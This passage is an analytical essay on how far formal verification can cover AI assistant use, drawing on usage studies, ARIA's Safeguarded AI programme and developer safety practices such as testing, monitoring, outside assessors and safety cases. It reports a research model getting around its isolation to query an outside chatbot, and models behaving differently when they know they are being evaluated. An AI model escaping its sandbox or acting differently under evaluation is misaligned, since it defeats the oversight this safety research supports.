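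The categories also do little to separate high-stakes requests from low-stakes ones. A second *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of chats donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reuses OpenAI's topics and points out that they are coarse. "Seeking information" includes interpreting symptoms, clarifying the law and looking up celebrity trivia. Shares of messages are therefore a poor guide to how much of the risk verification would cover.

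### Sorting requests by what a verifier could check

Estimating coverage from these data requires a decision about which safety condition counts, because a narrow enough condition can reach every message. OpenAI already gives one formal guarantee of this kind. It adds random noise to its usage statistics so that nobody can learn much from them about any single message, a technique called differential privacy. In the notes to the first release, OpenAI describes a guarantee of this form:

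P(a published result, with the message in the data) ≤ eᵋ × P(the same result, without it) + δ

Here δ is a very small number and ε sets the strength of the protection. Rijo reports an ε of 1 for July to September 2026, so including a message can multiply the probability of any published result by at most about 2.7, apart from δ. The guarantee applies equally to a message about a spreadsheet and one about a divorce. But it only limits what the statistics reveal about a message, and ChatGPT's reply to either one could still be bad advice.

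A more useful test is whether a formal check could settle most of what matters about the output. It divides requests into three groups:

- formal outputs, such as programs, database queries and calculations, for which somebody can write down mathematically what a correct result is
- checkable actions, such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting a file, which a gatekeeper can inspect and block before they happen
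- text for a reader, such as explanations, advice and stories, whose only effect is on the person who reads it (pictures belong here too)

This new sorting does not appear in any of the usage studies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the coverage figures that follow from it. Others could reasonably sort some uses differently, so each dataset gets a low and a high figure.

The low figure counts only requests that produce a technical output. In the 2025 study, about half of ChatGPT's technical messages asked for information or advice instead of a finished result, so the low figures for ChatGPT count only half of technical help. The split may have changed since then and may differ in Australia. Anthropic's labels already describe outputs, so the one-sixth figure for Claude does not need this correction.

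The high figure counts all technical help and all writing. It assumes that an agent sends, posts or files everything it writes, so every piece of writing ends in an action a gatekeeper could check. This assumption is deliberately generous, since many people only want a paragraph corrected.

| Dataset | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues | 3% | 33% |
| ChatGPT, Signals, July 2024 | 7% | 48% |
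| ChatGPT, Signals, September 2026 | 2% | 26% |
| ChatGPT, Australian WildChat users | 4% | 42% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | 17% | 50% |

On either figure, at least half of assistant use falls outside the first two groups. For ChatGPT in September 2026, that share is about three-quarters, even on the generous assumption.

The low figures better match what most people would mean by verifying the output. If an agent drafts and sends a complaint to a landlord, a gatekeeper can guarantee that the email goes only to the landlord, but it can't check whether the letter is wise or whether it gives away the tenant's case.

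However, the low figures leave out some formal content. A request for help with an equation counts as tutoring, although a computer can check the solution. If every tutoring message contained such a calculation, the low figure for the 2025 study would rise from about 3% to 13%. The true increase must be far smaller, because people also ask for lessons in history and languages, and because a lesson can be poor even when the solution is correct.

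Questions of fact are a harder case. Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal filter deletes doubtful claims and offers a guarantee. Accepting that guarantee for every request for information could raise the high figure for September 2026 by about 20 percentage points, to about 46%. But the filter's main assumption is least likely to hold across such varied requests.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the high estimate of the share of ChatGPT use that could be verified fell from 48% to 26%, and the low estimate fell from 7% to 2%. The estimates fell because the mix of requests changed, not because researchers became less able to verify code. The claim that "most AI use" lies outside formal guarantees therefore depends partly on who uses AI and what for, and it could become more or less true without any progress in mathematics.

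### Counting tokens instead of messages

Counting messages can be misleading because it gives a question about a film the same weight as a prompt that sets an agent to work for hours. Anthropic found that producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. A count of prompts would therefore give a typical blog post written in chat or Cowork 13 times the weight of one written in Claude Code.

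Tokens measure computing more directly. In Anthropic's data on work conversations in chat and Cowork, building an app typically takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation takes about a fifth as many. Building one app therefore typically uses as many tokens as about 15 or more explanations.

This could change the estimate considerably. Suppose that every technical conversation with Claude used three times the median and every other conversation used exactly the median. The technical sixth would then account for this share of all tokens:

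(1/6 × 3) / (1/6 × 3 + 5/6 × 1) = 37.5%

If the other conversations were all as short as explanations, the share would be 75%. Neither assumption is accurate, because a short script needs fewer tokens than an app and a long report needs more than an explanation. Totals also depend on averages, which a few very long sessions can push far above the median. Even so, technical work very probably takes a larger share of tokens than of conversations.

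Coding agents would raise it further. OpenAI's usage data omit its own agent, Codex, as well as business accounts, and the company says they therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses. Anthropic reports the token use of different outputs only for chat and Cowork. Suppose that agents use r tokens for every token in chat, that a share s of chat tokens goes to formal outputs, and that a share g of agent tokens does. The combined coverage is then:

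coverage by tokens = (s + g × r) / (1 + r)

For illustration, let g be 90%, since people also use coding agents to write blog posts and other text. With s at 37.5%, coverage is 64% if agents use as many tokens as chat and about 80% if they use four times as many. ChatGPT's technical share is much smaller. If its technical messages also used three times as many tokens as the others, s would be about 13%, and coverage would fall only to 51% and about 75%, respectively.

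These studies are not enough to determine r. Anthropic writes that most Claude use a year earlier was conversation, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks. If agents now use at least as many tokens as chat, around half or more of all tokens may go to outputs for which a formal specification is at least possible, even though the great majority of messages ask for text.

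Agents also take checkable actions, which barely appear in the chat data. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and installs software, and an interpreter can check each step against a rule, for example that the agent may write only inside one project folder. The same session can contain both formal outputs and checkable actions. Counting all its tokens as covered would still overstate the coverage, because following a rule about folders doesn't prove that the code is correct.

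Anthropic's data give another reason to treat the token figures as upper limits. Its researchers rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5, and types of output that used more tokens tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Mathematics, translation and short questions left the least to Claude's judgement, and apps, websites, games and presentations were among the outputs that left the most.

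So a disproportionate share of tokens goes to work that users have specified loosely. Someone who asks for a calculation has usually said exactly what they want, but someone who asks for "a website for my bakery" has left nearly everything open. Although the resulting program is a formal object, the request isn't, so a verifier would have almost nothing to compare the program with.

Delegation widens this gap. When people used Claude to produce scripts and code snippets, they left more to its judgement in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, by about half a point on the five-point scale. Anthropic attributes around two-thirds of the overall difference between the products to people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest to a different mix of outputs. As people hand over longer jobs with shorter instructions, the share of tokens spent on code can rise while the share that comes with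 a usable specification falls.

### Counting money

Use is harder to measure in money than in tokens, partly because money can mean what customers pay for AI or what the work is worth to them. Many ChatGPT users pay nothing, and subscribers don't pay by the message, while developers who build on a model usually pay by the token. Counting revenue would therefore give more weight to coding agents and business accounts than the consumer data do, and would probably show higher coverage than counting messages.

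Free accounts also have a higher share of personal use. Rijo found that about three-quarters of messages on ChatGPT's free plan in September 2026 were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, one of the paid plans.

Looking only at messages about work gets closer to economic value. In the 2025 study, technical help made up 10% of these messages and writing about 40%. The same method as before gives a low figure of 5% and a high figure of 50%, compared with 3% and 33% for all messages. The value of the work could still vary enormously from one message to another.

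Counting requests for finished work doesn't measure how much use could be verified either. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. OpenAI's classifier instructions define such requests broadly, with examples ranging from making an email more formal to writing a configuration file for software. An engineer could specify what the file must do, but the right degree of formality depends on the colleague who will read the email.

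Data on work activities suggest that assistants provide a good deal of value outside formal outputs. *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced figures for 165 work activities. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions made up the largest share of Americans' requests at work, at 21.6%. Giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. Decisions and advice together were more than four times as common as computer tasks.

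Chatterji and colleagues likewise argue that ChatGPT creates economic value by supporting decisions, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. Some decisions can be stated formally. A manager choosing the cheapest delivery schedule that meets every deadline could specify the costs and deadlines, and a verifier could check the answer. Choosing whom to promote is much more like the question about leaving a job. The published shares don't separate these two kinds of decision, and how much of AI's value guarantees could cover depends heavily on how common each kind is.

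Anthropic offers wages as a rough measure of what a task is worth. It matches each work conversation to the occupation that normally performs the task, and finds that conversations matched to better-paid occupations generally use more tokens. Marketing managers, for example, earn about twice as much per hour as editors, and conversations matched to marketing managers use about 2.5 times as many tokens. If this pattern held for all occupations, measuring use by wages would give much the same result as measuring it by tokens.

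Pharmacists are an exception. They earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants ($68 an hour against $24), yet conversations about their tasks use about one-twentieth as many tokens. An answer about whether two medicines interact can be very short and still matter a lot to the person who asked, but a token count would give it almost no weight. Part of such an answer could be formal, since a program can look up the two medicines in an approved table of interactions, but the advice on what to do next is text for a reader.

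The people who use AI most today also differ from the workforce as a whole. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of American employment. If AI spreads through the rest of the economy, the technical share of its value could fall, as the technical share of ChatGPT messages did. It could also rise if software takes over tasks that people now do without it.

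For the same reason, data on current usage can't confirm or refute Dalrymple's figures for coverage of value, which concern what AI could eventually do. The available measures suggest only that coverage of value is probably higher than coverage of messages, because the consumer data leave out much of the paid technical work. How much higher depends on the worth of advice and decisions, which these studies did not measure.

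### Code that could be verified mostly isn't

All these figures describe what somebody could check in principle. In practice, programmers formally verify very little of their code. They usually run tests, review one another's changes and fix whatever breaks later. A proof takes extra work, which has rarely been worthwhile for a script that somebody will use once and delete. If coverage means only guarantees that exist, it is close to zero for general assistants, even for technical uses.

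When a developer does obtain a proof, it covers only the properties that someone wrote down. For example, a shop might ask an assistant for a program that removes duplicate customers from its mailing list. An obvious specification is that no two entries in the result have the same email address, but a program that deletes the entire list also satisfies it.

The developer can add a condition that every email address in the old list must also appear in the new one. This stops the program from deleting everybody, but when a customer appears twice, with an old and a new postal address, it may keep the old one. A third condition can require it to keep the most recent entry. If a couple share an email address, though, the program will remove one of them and still meet its specification. Each correction is easy to write once somebody has noticed the problem, but the verifier can't detect it.

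These conditions concern correctness, and a correct program can still do harm. A program that copies every address from a website may meet its specification exactly and pass verification, whether its owner wants to back up the data or send fraudulent invoices. To rule out the fraud, the specification would have to describe how people are allowed to use the addresses, which again requires a model of the world outside the computer.

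Even the low coverage figures are therefore too high in one respect, because they count all technical output as if correctness were the only concern. That is nearly true for a sorting routine or a tax calculation. But if a program recommends which patients a clinic should call first, a developer can prove that the code ranks them by the chosen formula, and the proof won't show whether that formula is a good way to decide who waits.

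## November 2025 to 2026: the UK programme narrows, and what general assistants rely on instead

In November 2025, ARIA began to redirect its Safeguarded AI programme towards making proofs easy enough to produce that they could be used more widely. In the process it gave up its plan to demonstrate a safer alternative to general-purpose chat.

### What ARIA cancelled

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine-learning side of what ARIA's funding page calls a "general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow". The workflow was a procedure for building systems with safety guarantees in one field after another, such as energy networks or clinical trials, rather than a chatbot. ARIA had already funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

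In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had come to think he would probably choose none of them. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many abilities the money was meant to buy would soon arrive "by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and its chief executive agreed.

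Dalrymple's reason for the cancellation has nothing to do with whether anyone can specify safe conversation. Nobody built the workflow, so the cancellation is not evidence that it would have failed. ARIA had wanted an organisation with strong governance and security to develop these AI abilities, but it now expects to get them from commercial models.

ARIA also cancelled the next funding round for real-world applications such as energy and supply chains. According to ARIA's programme page, these projects were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than "the general-purpose chat API", the interface through which developers send a model any text and get a reply. ARIA had planned them on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which it now considers falsified. ARIA's restricted alternative would have had to compete with powerful models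 that anyone could already use, the problem Hatfield-Dodds had warned about.

Existing projects continued. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified where guaranteed AI would be most useful.

### The second thesis

Dalrymple later became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme now tries to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

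The loss of that agreement matters more for ordinary use than the cancelled £18 million. Under Dalrymple's first thesis, conversation could go without guarantees only because the agreement would have held back frontier AI in the meantime. People already talk to frontier systems, and the programme provides no guarantees for those conversations.

Ammann lists 39 example domains for the new toolkit, including cryptographic libraries, processors, medical devices, water treatment, vaccine supply and climate prediction. None is open-ended conversation, personal advice or writing. The nearest are healthcare triage, research planning and the construction of scientific knowledge bases, all of which have a defined task.

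The thesis does include one kind of advice, which Ammann calls "certified decision-support", such as a planning tool whose recommendations come with guarantees relative to a formal model. A builder could receive a construction schedule with a proof that it never assigns one crane to two sites at once, but the proof would not show that the building is worth putting up.

Other parts of the plan come closer to covering ordinary language. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said the toolkit would extend beyond controlling physical systems to "more informal knowledge", though he did not define the phrase. Ammann wants tools that help people move between informal intentions and formal specifications, including when their knowledge is tacit or partial, and methods for groups to deliberate over which risks are acceptable. These tools could help people write down which futures count as harm, the step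 missing from the career example. People would still have to do this before a verifier could check anything, which is more practical for a hospital's triage system than for a stranger's question.

For scientific models, Ammann suggests that verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Nobody can prove that a model of an epidemic is true, because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. But a program could check that the number of infected people in the model never exceeds the population, and that its hospital and transmission components use the same definition of a "case".

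The same idea could be applied to advice, although Ammann does not propose this. Suppose a user has two months' rent saved, and an assistant tells them to keep six months' rent in reserve and to resign tomorrow without another job. Once a model has translated the reply into formulas, a solver could find the contradiction without any definition of a good life. The check is useful but weak, because an assistant can give bad advice without contradicting itself.

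Ammann also acknowledges that the plan depends partly on the AI agents that carry it out. It assumes the agents can speed up formal work "without needing to be blindly trusted", but how much they help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. If an agent leaves a condition out of a specification, people have to catch the omission, and Ammann expects small teams to supervise large fleets of agents. One of her open questions is whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The route to formal guarantees therefore relies partly on the same alignment methods as general assistants do.

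### How developers protect general assistants

The developers of general assistants combine several methods and do not claim to have proved that their products are safe. OpenAI described its approach on 18 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed summary in the Japanese press, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers:

- alignment training, which teaches the model to behave as its developers intend
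- isolation, which limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach
- safeguards that judge requests and actions and block dangerous ones
- monitoring, which looks for abnormal behaviour so that people can step in

If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert somebody. OpenAI changes how much it relies on each layer as a model moves from research to use by its staff and then to public release. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. After release it relies more on alignment, both because the model has by then had more safety training and several reviews, and because an assistant isolated from its users would be useless.

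In ordinary conversation, general assistants rely mainly on alignment training, which shapes every reply. People or another AI system compare possible replies, and developers then adjust the model towards the better ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how Anthropic has used a written list of principles for this. One principle is to prefer the reply that makes the fewest unsupported assumptions about the user. Developers can apply a principle like this to career advice as easily as to any other topic, without formally defining "unsupported".

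Bloomfield and Rushby study the safety of critical computer systems such as those in aircraft. They find these training techniques rather effective but don't count them as assurance. For them, assurance requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound, and training makes bad replies less likely without showing how unlikely they are. Guardrails inside the model have a similar weakness, because if the model misunderstands a question, the guardrail probably does too.

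Bloomfield and Rushby would rather trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler, independent checks. This works best when engineers know what the system is for and can list what might go wrong. The makers of a general assistant can't know this. For example, a guard that receives only a request to rewrite an essay cannot distinguish a student polishing their English from a plagiarist. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules enforced by such guards give only weak assurance. They are no more optimistic about GS AI, which they call "speculative".

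### What a clean test record shows

Testing before release can provide a number. Suppose an assistant gives a seriously bad reply to a fraction p of requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, which is evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. The limit is where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

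The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest names for different levels of assurance and tie the levels to rough failure rates. The table applies these levels to an imaginary assistant that sends a billion replies a day.

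| Failure rate | Assurance | Clean tests needed | Bad replies at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Weak | 3,000 | 1 million a day |
| 1 in a million | Modest | 3 million | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a billion | Strong | 3 billion | 1 a day |
| 1 in a trillion | Exceptional | 3 trillion | 1 in about three years |

Aircraft makers reach the third level, measured per hour of flight, by combining testing with a detailed understanding of their designs. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours of failure-free testing can support a prediction of about 10n more hours without failure. They consider such detailed understanding infeasible for today's AI, so confidence in it has to depend more on testing.

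The 3/n rule is a mathematical argument with stated assumptions, like the conformal filter that deletes doubtful claims. Its most important assumption is that future requests resemble the tested ones. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must draw cases at random from real use, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. All three are difficult when testing a general assistant.

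Random tests can miss a rare subject. If one request in 100,000 is about stopping an antidepressant, there is a 97% chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains none. The assistant could give dangerous advice every time somebody asks about it and still pass every test. The overall bound would be correct, but it would not help those users. To protect them, a developer needs a separate sample of such questions, and another for every other subject that matters.

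The mix of requests also changes, so a sample of ChatGPT messages from 2024 would represent current use poorly. A new version of the model needs new tests. Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for a wording that fails and then repeating it. The rule also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour.

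If the judges recognise only a fraction s of the bad replies, the bound weakens to 3/(s × n). Missing half of the bad replies doubles the bound to 6/n. For "Should I leave my job?", nobody can say what s is, because people disagree about which replies are bad.

A formal guarantee can cover every possible prompt, including an attacker's, as Emde and colleagues' bound on off-topic replies does. Testing provides little evidence about prompts unlike those in the sample, but it requires only someone who can recognise a failure. A panel of doctors, for example, can usually agree on which replies about antidepressants are dangerous without defining harm mathematically. Testing can therefore cover much more of conversation than proof can, but with much less certainty.

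Many tests before release look for particular failures instead of sampling at random. OpenAI runs automated attacks on its most advanced models to find failures such as attempts to get around security limits. Such tests are better at finding problems, but 3/n does not apply to them. They are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot, because a few clear successes can establish an ability, while a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong method. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that the company's Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

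Developers can fix the failures they find, but how much this helps depends on how many different faults there are. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which two systems each fail once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and the second has 100,000 faults that each appear once in 100 billion. After a billion uses, the first system's engineers have seen essentially all of its faults and can repair them. The second system's engineers have seen about 1%, so repairing those barely changes the failure rate. A general assistant is probably more like the second system, because people ask it about everything.

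### Monitoring in use

Monitoring deals with failures that testers missed. Automated systems review what a model does, flag suspicious behaviour for people to examine and in some cases stop the work. OpenAI says it monitors nearly all internal and external use of its frontier models.

How much this helps depends on how often the monitor catches a failure. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of tasks and the monitor catches a fraction d of those cases in time, the rate of uncaught failures is:

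uncaught failures = p × (1 − d)

With p at one in 10,000 and d at 90%, one task in 100,000 ends in an uncaught failure. But people can only measure d on failures they know about. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system running. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. This is encouraging evidence about those cases, but it doesn't provide a value of d for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

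On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central switch that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch shortens the time between that decision and the halt, but people or software still have to notice the problem and decide to act.

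Stopping an agent quickly can prevent its next action, but it helps less in conversation, where the user may read a bad answer as soon as it appears. Developers can use reports of bad answers to improve the next version, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider reasonable where the consequences of failure are tolerable. They are tolerable in most conversations, but not always when the assistant gives advice about medicines.

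OpenAI's investigations after release also have a limited scope. They cover the use of its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, illicit copying of the models, and misbehaviour by the models themselves. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that adds harmful manipulation to the risks it assesses. These risks do not include career advice that is honest but poor. OpenAI has concentrated its strongest controls on a small share of use that may carry much of the risk.

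### Outside assessors

A developer that tests and monitors its own models has a stake in the result. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations would examine its safety work from inside the company.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims they will assess: that training did not encourage such subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first three depend heavily on the last, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if nobody could have detected it.

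METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

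None of this produces a bound on failures. An outside assessor can make it more credible that a company ran suitable tests and reported them honestly, and may find something the company overlooked. How much an assessor can contribute depends on what it may see and publish. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

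Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that assessors would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. The agreements let Apollo and Transluce explain publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions.

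These first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they will provide little direct evidence about the public's conversations with assistants. Transluce's review of tests for manipulation comes closest to providing such evidence.

### Safety cases

A safety case can bring all this evidence together. It starts with the claim that the system is safe enough for a given use, breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. A safety case may contain a proof but does not need one, so somebody could write a safety case for a chatbot.

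OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover the training of models, not the quality of the advice they later give.

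A small example shows what a proof could add. Suppose a health service wants to claim that its chatbot never recommends more than the safe dose of a medicine. The argument needs three smaller claims:

- the maximum dose in the leaflet is right for these patients
- the system correctly translates the doses in replies into formulas
- every translated dose is within the maximum

Pharmacists might be 99% confident of the first claim, and testers 95% confident of the second. If tests also give 95% confidence in the third, the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 1% + 5% + 5%, or 11%. The service can then be at least 89% confident in the whole argument, even if the errors are related.

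If a solver proves the third claim for every reply, its 5% disappears and the minimum rises to 94%. To go higher, the service would need better evidence about the patients and the translation, which the solver can't provide.

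## 2025 to 2026: AI learns to write proofs, and whether the limit is permanent

Until recently, a shortage of proofs was also an obstacle to formal guarantees for complex systems. In early 2025, Ammann cited rapid progress on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. AI systems had gone from solving 26% of the problems to solving 63% within a year. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, appeared a month later.

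The programs that check proofs have improved too. Lean relies on a small checker called a kernel, and during 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. It checks all of Lean's main library in about 100 seconds. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used it on the Riemann proof. People still have to trust the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program and the set theory behind its consistency proof, but these risks are small compared with those in a model of the world.

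GS AI's plan to have untrusted AI systems search for proofs is therefore far more credible than it was in 2023. Easier proofs could also extend guarantees to uses where they had been possible only in principle. But even with Claude, only about a sixth of conversations produce technical outputs, and most other requests lacked a statement to prove.

### Stating what to prove

Even in mathematics, writing the right statement takes care. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles, because Lean accepts a false statement as long as it is well formed. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI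 had never claimed that it did.

A successful proof is some evidence that a mathematical theorem has been stated correctly, because a misstated theorem is often false and so cannot be proved. Xena makes this point about the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has formally proved. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the strongest evidence that these definitions are correct is that the proof works.

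This evidence is much weaker for safety specifications, where a common mistake is to require too little, as with the mailing-list program that could delete every customer. A condition that requires less is easier to prove. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) used 182 examples in the verification language Dafny whose specifications didn't match the requirements, and all of them passed verification.

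Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. They may want 1, 2, 3, 4, or every repeated number gone, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A formal specification can express either wish exactly, but Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

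Software can at least make the user's job easier. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which result they want. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. They didn't have to write formulas, because a few examples were enough to rule out the wrong interpretations.

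AI systems have also become much better at writing the specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier on 164 small programming problems. A specification passed if it accepted the correct results and the testers' AI could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong results. The best model passed on 28% of the problems. By November 2026, *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had trained a model that succeeded on 84.3% of the paper's own test problems and 90.5% of an outside set, with four attempts at each problem. Before this training, the model had succeeded on 14.3% and 21.9%. The two studies use different languages and criteria, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

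That training worked because programming problems come with test cases. Wang, Yuan and colleagues paired each specification with a version that a computer can run, then rewarded the model when that version accepted results known to be correct and rejected those known to be incorrect. There is no comparable set of agreed right and wrong answers to "Should I leave my job?" Rapid progress on specifications for code is therefore weak evidence of similar progress on specifications for advice.

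The proofs also leave some errors undetected. Experts reviewed 300 of the problems that AuXSpec's automated process had formalized and found mistakes in 21. In nine cases, the specification and its runnable version contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they agreed could not reveal it.

Existing code can also mislead a model. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a program that might be wrong. For some faulty programs, the models wrote specifications that were too weak to expose the bug, or that described what the program did instead of what it should do. These programs then passed verification. Reasoning about programs in ordinary language predicted more accurately whether the programs met their requirements.

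One safeguard is to separate the tasks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the statement before another tries to prove it, so the prover can't choose an easier one. Amster and colleagues have one model translate a specification back into English without seeing the original request, and another compare the translation with the request. This caught 94.5% of the faulty specifications in Dafny and 88.4% in Lean. The comparison can detect a missing condition, but the request still has to be clear enough to compare against.

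### Knowing that the model fits the world

Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a safety certificate for a grid controller depends on a model of the physical world. Better provers help indirectly with such models, because engineers who no longer have to keep proofs short could model Britain's grid region by region instead of as a single point, or allow for more simultaneous failures.

AI systems can also propose models and search for observations that contradict them, but they still need the observations. A grid operator can record frequency continuously, while the developer of an assistant seldom learns what a user did after reading a reply. More data on users would improve predictions of their behaviour but reduce their privacy, and a faster theorem prover would not supply that data. Showing that either this lack of data or the difficulty of writing specifications is permanent would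 require an argument that holds regardless of future progress.

### Rice's theorem and systems designed for proof

Critics often cite Rice's theorem as a mathematical argument that the limit is permanent. The theorem covers any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

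To see why, suppose an algorithm could tell, for every AI system, whether it ever sends a particular forbidden message. For any program P that sends no messages, we could build a system that runs P and then sends the forbidden message if P finishes. The algorithm's answer would then reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

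This argument doesn't rule out a proof about one particular system. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can check arbitrary AI systems, but point out that people can still build an unlimited number of provably aligned ones from components and operations with proven properties. Omohundro made the same point in 2024, writing that engineers don't need to verify general software because they are designing their systems for verification.

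An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a simple construction. Let M be any AI model that always finishes, and let J be a judge, a program that reads an input i and an output o and returns 1 if the output is acceptable. The combined system is:

- M(i), if J(i, M(i)) = 1
- a fixed reply that the judge accepts, otherwise

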